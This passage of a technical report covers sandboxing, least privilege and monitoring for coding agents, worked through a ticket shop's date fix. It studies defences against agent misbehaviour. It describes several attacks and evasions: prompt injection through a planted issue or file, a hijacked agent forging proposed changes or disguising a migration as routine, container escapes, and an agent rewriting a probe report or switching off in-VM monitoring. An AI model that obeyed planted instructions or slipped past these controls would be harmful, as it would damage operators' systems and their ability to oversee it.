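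The agent proposes its fix by calling a tool on a second server, named "safe outputs". According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), this server checks the format of the request, adds the request to a file and reports success, although no pull request exists yet.

Once the agent has stopped, a detection job runs a second AI agent to check the file, the patch and the original task for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. This second agent has no write permission, and if it finds a threat, the workflow ends. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, so the shop should add ordinary scanners to the job, such as TruffleHog, which searches for passwords and keys.

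If the detection job finds nothing, a job with write permission takes over. It handles the requests in a fixed order:

1. It checks that each request has the right format for its type.
2. It counts the requests. If the agent proposed two pull requests, the job rejects the whole batch.
3. It removes dangerous content from titles and text.
4. It removes links to sites outside the operator's list, if there is one.
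5. If a request names another repository, it checks that the operator has allowed that repository.
6. It replaces temporary references, for example to an issue that doesn't exist yet, with real ones.

The job opens the pull request only after that. The specification limits each write job to the permissions its task needs, so a job that posts comments can't change code.

This separation limits the agent's ability to correct itself. The agent has already stopped by the time the write job rejects a request, so it can't try again as it would after a failed test.

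GitHub also acknowledges that a comment can pass every check and still mislead its readers, and that a scanner can miss a password in an unfamiliar format. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. The compiler's strict mode rejects write permissions for the agent, as well as settings that would let data flow from a private repository into a public one, so the shop should leave strict mode on.

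### The gateway's access to Docker

GitHub's MCP gateway starts MCP server containers through the host's Docker socket, so anyone who takes over the gateway effectively has root on the runner. GitHub counts the gateway, the firewall and the API proxy as privileged containers, and says its other guarantees may not hold if this layer fails.

Mistakes in the gateway are risky because it handles requests that a hijacked agent wrote. Those requests should determine only which tool runs and with what arguments. The image, the mounted folders and the privileges of each server's container should come from the compiled workflow, where the agent can't change them. The operator should pin the server images by digest and install the gateway's security updates as quickly as the kernel's.

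Keeping the write job separate limits the damage if an attacker takes over the agent's machine. GitHub's hosted runners give each job a fresh virtual machine, so the attacker would get the model key and the MCP credentials, but not the write token. The attacker could forge the file of proposed changes, but the later jobs would still check it. If a permanent runner executes both jobs, an attacker with root on the host could also reach the write token, so a company with its own runners should put the write job on a different machine.

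The ticket shop has only three MCP servers, and they never change during a run, so its pipeline can start them before the agent and give its own tool proxy no access to Docker.

### Terok's Git gateway and Kubernetes admission rules

The Terok environment stages changes earlier than GitHub does. Before a task starts, Terok creates a separate Git repository on the host and copies the project into it. The agent can commit, branch and push as usual, but its changes go only to this copy. It can't reach the real repository or any branch that Terok didn't copy. A person then looks at the result and forwards the commits or files worth keeping.

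In GitHub's system, the proposal appears in the shared repository before anyone has reviewed it, and a new pull request often starts pipeline jobs that run the agent's code. In Terok, the code stays in quarantine until a person forwards it, so the project's pipeline can't run it by accident, but colleagues can't comment on the change in the usual place. Vyskočil and colleagues plan to let pull requests and issues pass through the gateway in both directions, if they can do so safely.

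Neither system protects a production cluster from an agent that has a credential for it. Kubernetes can, using admission rules that its API server applies to each requested change before accepting it. Podala Narasimha gives a sample rule that stops agents from deleting workloads and directs them to open a pull request instead. It also stops them from scaling a workload down to zero copies or making edits in the cluster's control namespaces. The rule still applies if the agent bypasses the tool proxy and contacts the API server directly with a stolen agent token.

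The sample allows many other direct changes, such as replacing a program's image. It covers only two kinds of workload, so an operator would need ordinary access permissions to stop an agent from deleting a storage volume, as one did at PocketOS. It also applies only to accounts in the `agents` namespace. In Podala Narasimha's design, tool servers make the changes through their own accounts, so an operator who copies the sample has to add those accounts.

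If the ticket shop ran its site on Kubernetes, it could refuse every direct change to production from its agent and tool servers. The main part of a rule covering all creations, updates and deletions would be:

```yaml
matchConditions:
  - name: agent-accounts
    expression: >-
      'system:serviceaccounts:agents' in request.userInfo.groups ||
      'system:serviceaccounts:agent-tools' in request.userInfo.groups
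  - name: production-only
    expression: "request.namespace == 'production'"
validations:
  - expression: "false"
    message: "Propose this change in a pull request."
```

The change then has to go through Git. In a setup known as GitOps, a program such as Argo CD or Flux watches the repository and updates the cluster to match it. The admission rule doesn't cover that program's account, so anyone who can merge into the main branch can change production. The rule is therefore effective only if that branch is well protected.

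### The date fix from proposal to rollback

The ticket shop's fix changes `src/dates.py` and adds a database column for time zones. The shop gives each step its own identity, so that no single credential can take a change from the sandbox to the live site:

| Step | Identity | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the fix | `build-repair`, the agent | Read the repository and stage one pull request |
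| Test the patch | `patch-test` | Read the patch and the packages |
| Open the pull request | `pr-writer` | Create a branch and a pull request in this repository |
| Review and merge | A developer | Approve the change and merge it into the main branch |
| Build the image | `image-builder` | Read the main branch and upload an image |
| Deploy to staging | `staging-deploy` | Change the staging site |
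| Add the column | `migrate` | Run one approved script on the production database |
| Release | `production-release` | Deploy one approved image and set its share of visitors |
| Roll back | `production-rollback` | Send all visitors back to the previous image |

The `pr-writer` identity can do more than its task requires, because on GitHub the permission to create a branch also allows changes to other branches. The shop should protect the main branch so that only a reviewed pull request can change it. According to Itdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management*, GitHub's early preview never merged an agent's pull request automatically. Branch protection would prevent unreviewed merges even if the product's policy changed. If anybody adds a commit after the review, the approval should lapse.

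After the merge, `image-builder` makes the image from the reviewed source, and `staging-deploy` installs it on the staging site. No one has to approve this step. In Podala Narasimha's scheme, agents may read and propose changes anywhere. They may make changes freely in development, with a notification in staging, and with approval in production. Deletions need approval even in development, and the scheme forbids them in production.

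The staging site shows event times correctly, so a developer asks for a production release. The approval page lists the image's digest, the migration script and the result of a trial run. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a fingerprint of the exact call and lets it expire, so nobody can reuse it for something else. The shop can do the same and create the credentials for `migrate` and `production-release` only after approval.

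The migration runs first. It only adds a column, which the old version of the site ignores, so the shop can later go back to the old version without touching the database. Deleting or renaming a column would break the old version, so those changes should wait until the new version has run without trouble for a while. None of the identities in the table can delete backups.

The shop then does a canary release, sending a small share of visitors to the new version and comparing their errors with everyone else's. A small company has to choose the share carefully because it has few orders. If the shop takes 400 orders an hour and sends 5% of visitors to the new version for half an hour, the new version handles about ten orders. If a bug makes one order in ten fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With 25% of visitors for an hour, the new version handles about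 100 orders, and at least one failure is almost certain.

If errors rise above a fixed limit, `production-rollback` sends everyone back to the old image. The rollback needs no approval, because this identity can do nothing else and waiting would prolong the damage. It doesn't repair what the faulty version has already done. Customers may have tickets with the wrong time, and failed confirmation emails may still be waiting in a queue. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) regard recovery as complete only when both the service and its queues are back to an acceptable state.

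The agent can read the error reports and propose another fix, which starts again at the top of the table. After two failed releases for the same fault, the shop should stop the agent and hand the problem to a developer. Podala Narasimha recommends this kind of circuit breaker because repair loops can happen without an attacker and are probably the most likely harm in practice.

Little evidence supports letting the agent run the release itself. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight limits. Nobody had measured the effect of those two on a production service in a controlled comparison. The audit left out most coding agents, but the lack of evidence still matters here because releasing software is operations work.

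### What government agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), treats excessive privilege as a central danger. In one of its examples, a company lets an agent write anywhere on its computers so that the agent can install updates. An insider from outside the IT team asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the insider's don't.

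The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and the fewest privileges its task requires. High-impact actions should use credentials issued just in time, as the ticket shop's release does. A central policy service should check authorisation on every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at start-up. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

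Under the same guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise, a hijacked agent at the ticket shop could describe a migration as routine and skip the database team's approval.

Operators should widen an agent's access in phases and withdraw it after failures. The preview mode in GitHub's system suits the first phase because the write job reports what it would have done but changes nothing. The shop could compare a few weeks of these reports with what its developers would have accepted, then let the agent open real pull requests.

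The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. By that advice, the ticket shop's agent may propose a date fix but should not release it. It is less clear whether reading the company's private code counts as "non-sensitive", and the shop would have to judge that.

The guidance includes no measurements of how much each practice helps, and some practices are demanding, such as having agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. A small company would do better to start with separate identities and short-lived credentials, which the large cloud providers already supply.

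### Does review only postpone approval fatigue?

Developers who approve permission prompts without reading them may do the same with pull requests. Goel rates human approval as the most secure option for sensitive operations but lists approval fatigue among its drawbacks. Podala Narasimha accepts that an agent can propose a subtly harmful pull request, and that only a good review can then stop it. Vyskočil and colleagues cite a study of over 33,000 agent-written pull requests, which found that reviewing them properly takes growing human effort, especially for thorough security checks.

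Vyskočil and colleagues concede that their Git gateway returns some of the burden to the user, and that a covert change is hard to spot. They reply that the user checks the result, not every step. If a date fix takes forty commands and three edits, the developer reads one short patch instead of answering dozens of prompts. A patch also shows things that a single command can't, such as a deleted test.

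A wrongly approved command may destroy a database within seconds, but staging, a canary release and a rollback can still limit the harm from a wrongly approved pull request. These safeguards work well for faults that show up as errors, but not for a backdoor, which may cause no errors until somebody uses it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people review agents' pull requests more carefully than they answer prompts. Podala Narasimha proposes counting approvals and response times for each incident but reports no results. The case for reviewing finished changes is still convincing for small patches, but it is much weaker for a 2,000-line patch, which a tired developer may well approve after reading the first page.

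The ticket shop should therefore limit what reaches its reviewers. The write job can reject any patch from the agent that changes more than, say, 200 lines. The shop can require a second reviewer for changes to pipeline files, build scripts or the package list. It can also pause new repairs while two of the agent's pull requests are waiting, though this will leave some builds broken until morning.

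## How can an operator check that the controls work?

An operator has to test each control by trying something it should refuse, because a normal run looks much the same with the control on or off. The ticket shop's agent would still fix the date test if somebody had forgotten to make a mount read-only. Sometimes a control is off by design. According to Claude Code's sandbox documentation, if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands unconfined. Nobody reads that warning in an unattended pipeline, but the setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code stop instead.

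A product label is weak evidence too. For example, Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves the file tools, MCP servers and hooks on the host, according to its guide to sandbox environments. Products with the same kind of isolation also differ. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products with their default settings, three of them based on microVMs. One of the three had a system-call filter on every thread of its virtual machine monitor, and another had none. The products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt fixes to their isolation software. The paper never counts an inconclusive test as a pass, which is a sensible rule for operators as well.

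### Scoring the ticket shop's sandbox

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which George Fahmy published in March 2026, splits "sandboxed" into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- **0:** Nothing enforces the limit.
- **1:** The agent's programs can ignore the limit, as they can with proxy variables on an open network.
- **2:** Separate software enforces the limit, and the operator can reconfigure it.
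- **3:** The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- **4:** The limit is structural. For example, a sandbox with no network device has no connection to misuse.

Fahmy warns in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds) that the most common setup, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security.

Fahmy has a commercial interest in the taxonomy. PlatformCon lists Fahmy as chief executive of Stakpak, whose product Warden is one of the 26 that the taxonomy scores. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, which recommends the taxonomy, is by the chief executive of Coder, another vendor. The article does note that nearly all the published scores come from reading documentation, not hands-on tests.

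Following the scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the ticket shop's setup might score as follows:

| Layer | The shop's control | Strength |
|---|---|---:|
| 1. Compute isolation | Container with a seccomp filter and no capabilities | 3 |
| 2. Resource limits | Kernel limits on memory, processor time and processes | 3 |
| 3. Filesystem | Read-only root, with only the job's own files mounted | 3 |
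| 4. Network | No network device, but a socket to a proxy with an allowlist | 2 |
| 5. Credentials | Tokens that stay in the proxies | 4 |
| 6. Actions | Tool proxy with fixed rules | 2 |
| 7. Observability | Job records and proxy logs, but no full record of commands | 1 |

The network layer should score below 4. Having no network device could justify a 4, but traffic can still leave through the proxy, which is ordinary software, and the guide advises choosing the lower score when in doubt.

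Going through the layers shows that the hardened command doesn't limit how much the agent can write to its job directory, so a runaway test could fill the runner's disk. This gap doesn't lower the score, because the other kernel limits are enough for a score of 3.

The taxonomy also uses fixed rules to turn the scores into verdicts on seven threats. For example, data theft counts as "addressed" if the filesystem, network and credential layers each score at least 2. The shop addresses six of the threats but only partly addresses supply-chain compromise because its observability score is too low.

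Those verdicts are too generous. Claude Cowork would probably have met the rule for data theft before Anthropic fixed its proxy, yet at that time a planted file could cause data to be sent out through an approved domain. The rule for escapes accepts a filtered container, which the guide rates as strong as gVisor, but Copy Fail worked from a default container. The 4 for credentials assumes an escape wouldn't reach the proxies, but the shop runs them on the same kernel as the agent.

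The taxonomy is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for grading a finished setup. TechRadar notes that the taxonomy doesn't cover what happens after containment fails or how quickly an alert reaches a person.

### Six actions that should fail

The taxonomy comes with a test program, `ast-probe`, which runs inside a sandbox and scores each layer. It avoids destructive actions, for instance by opening a file for writing and closing it unchanged. It can't detect logging on the host, and it can't judge how a sandbox protects credentials if it finds none. The ticket shop also needs tests of its own rules:

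| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Change a dummy file in a read-only mount | "Read-only file system" |
| Contact a test server that isn't on the allowlist, through the proxy and then directly by its address | "403 Forbidden", then "Network is unreachable" |
| Search files and environment variables for a dummy credential that the shop keeps on the runner | No match |
| Call a hidden tool by name | An error from the tool proxy, and no entry in the tool server's log |
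| Look for a file that an earlier test run saved in its home folder | "No such file or directory" |
| Request a package while the network proxy is stopped | A connection error |

These tests are harmless even if a control fails, because the shop owns the server, the credential is worthless, and the hidden tool only records that it ran.

The exact error matters because an action can fail for reasons unrelated to the control being tested. The dummy file should belong to user 10001, the agent's user. If it belonged to root, ordinary permissions would refuse the change even on a writable mount, and the operator could mistake "Permission denied" for a pass. Similarly, a failed connection to a test server doesn't show that the controls blocked it if the server was down.

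An operator should also run each test once with the control switched off and check that the forbidden action succeeds. *Six results from building agent containment* shows why with the example of a mechanism built to add up an agent's risky actions across sessions. The mechanism passed all 24 of its tests, but a later probe showed that it could never have been triggered.

Permitted actions need tests too, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass all six tests. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) presents Boundary-Bench, a program that measures how coding agents perform under security restrictions. Before each run, it checks that every restriction works, that attempts to bypass them fail, and that permitted operations succeed. If a required check fails, it discards the sandbox and starts a fresh one. The ticket shop could add one permitted download and one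 ordinary test run to its tests.

The last test in the table checks that a broken control blocks the agent instead of letting everything through. In *Parallax* (2026), a design that separates an agent's reasoning from the execution of its actions, an action doesn't run if any check on it crashes or times out.

The pipeline should run the tests itself, as user 10001, before the agent starts. Some tools let the agent run the tests. For example, ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* reports what a program in the sandbox can reach, and users of a command-line agent can ask the agent to start it. ControlPlane warns that the tool doesn't guard against an agent that rewrites the report.

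The first four tests should be quick enough to run before every job, and a failure should stop the job. The other two can run every night, since one needs two runs and the other interrupts the proxy. The shop should repeat all six after any change to the image, Docker, the kernel, the proxy rules, the tool servers or the agent program. Passing shows that the known rules are active, but it can't rule out an unknown flaw, and none of these tests would have failed because of Copy Fail, for example.

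### Joining the logs into one account

GitHub's agent system keeps logs at each boundary. According to GitHub, its firewall records destinations, its API proxy records requests to the model, and its MCP gateway records tool calls. The agent's container also logs sensitive actions such as reading environment variables. The ticket shop could record:

| Boundary | Events |
|---|---|
| Pipeline | Commit, image digest, container options, test results, tokens issued and revoked, clean-up |
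| Container | Start, exit, and processes killed for lack of memory |
| Network proxy | Host, method, path, data volume and decision |
| Tool proxy | Tool, arguments, rule, decision and approver |
| Write job | Patch fingerprint, checks and pull request number |
| Release jobs | Image digest, approval, share of visitors and rollbacks |

Every log entry from the run should include the job number, which the proxies can get from the job's own socket. After the run, the pull request number identifies the merged commit, and the commit identifies the image digest. A developer who finds a fault on the live site can then trace it back to the run that proposed the change.

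Suppose the combined log for job 4127 contains these entries:

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:04:10 | Pipeline | Starts the agent after all tests pass |
| 21:10:58 | Tool proxy | Allows the agent to read issue 318 |
| 21:11:03 | Network proxy | Refuses a connection to an unknown host |
| 21:11:09 | Tool proxy | Denies a restart of `web` in production |
| 21:11:10 | Pipeline | Stops the job and revokes the package token |

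Neither proxy's log would show the whole sequence. An operator who reads both has reason to suspect that issue 318 contains a planted instruction, but somebody has to read the issue to be sure. If that person asks another agent to investigate, the second agent reads the same text. When Anthropic discussed its February phishing prompt on its internal chat, it added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

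Ordinary runs also produce refusals. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, nobody attacked the agents, but 675 of 2,051 runs under the strictest rules included at least one blocked action. Runs that hit the network restrictions averaged 10.5 network refusals. If every refusal triggered an alert, the ticket shop's developers would soon start ignoring alerts. The pipeline should stop the job for events with few innocent explanations, such as a request that contains the dummy credential or an attempt to restart production.

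The logs should go straight to storage where neither the agent nor the proxies can delete them. The proxies should remove access tokens from each entry before writing it, so that nobody can steal them from the log.

### What a virtual machine hides

If the ticket shop moved its agent to a microVM, its compute isolation score would rise from 3 to 4. But endpoint security software on the host, which can monitor a container's processes, would no longer detect the agent's commands. Anthropic had the same problem with Cowork.

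The shop could run a monitoring program inside the virtual machine and send the events out as they happen. That would help with ordinary mistakes, but an agent with root could switch the program off. The proxies' logs would still be reliable, but they record only what leaves the virtual machine. If the agent deleted a test, for example, the deletion would show up only in the finished patch.

That is probably acceptable for the ticket shop, whose virtual machine would hold little besides a copy of the code, but it may not be for a bank that has to monitor all its machines live. Anthropic advises raising the issue with security teams early.

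### Why people switch sandboxes off

A sandbox doesn't protect people who have stopped using it. In the survey by Prasakis, seven of the 68 agent users had stopped using sandboxes, and six of those seven said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. The most common complaints among the 33 current and former sandbox users were having to set everything up again (8 people), networking problems (8), and difficulty sharing files with the host (7).

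Prasakis then built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, and compared it with four others that run locally on a Mac and offer a command line. The comparison used 23 yes-or-no tests based on those complaints. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the task, however awkward.

| Sandbox | File sharing (of 9) | Networking (of 5) | Set-up (of 9) | Total (of 23) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
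| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis separately recorded friction, defined as three or more extra steps compared with working directly on the Mac. To copy in a file from outside the project, users of Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox or SmolVM have to open another terminal, remember the sandbox's name and type the destination. SideKernel users can drag the file into the agent's window and approve the transfer. Users of Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM must choose which network ports to share before the sandbox starts, and must restart it to add another.

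Prasakis designed SideKernel, chose the tests and scored them, so its tie for first place is weak evidence that it is easier to use than the others. Some of its convenience also weakens the isolation. SideKernel automatically makes any port opened in the sandbox available on the host, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service.

Friction matters because users notice every extra step but rarely see the attacks the sandbox stops. At the ticket shop, the sandbox is part of the pipeline, so developers can't forget to start it. But a developer with an urgent release and a blocked download may well add a wildcard to the allowlist and never remove it. The shop should make exceptions easy to request, record who approved them, and have them expire after a day or so.

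Restrictions also hinder agents. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 agents on 89 coding tasks, first without restrictions and then with an allowlist, read-only system folders and no root access. With the restrictions, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The restrictions made seven tasks impossible. When agents failed the other tasks, they had mostly run out of time or produced a wrong answer, and had rarely given up early.

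The losses were fairly predictable from whether each task's reference solution still worked under the restrictions. On the 50 tasks where it did, agents' success rate hardly changed, going from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks where it failed but another solution was possible, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

Before it switches on its agent, the ticket shop can make a similar check by replaying a few dozen of its developers' past repairs in the hardened container. If a repair fails because a system library is missing, the shop can add the library to the image. If it fails because it needs access that the agent shouldn't have, the pipeline should send that kind of repair to a developer.
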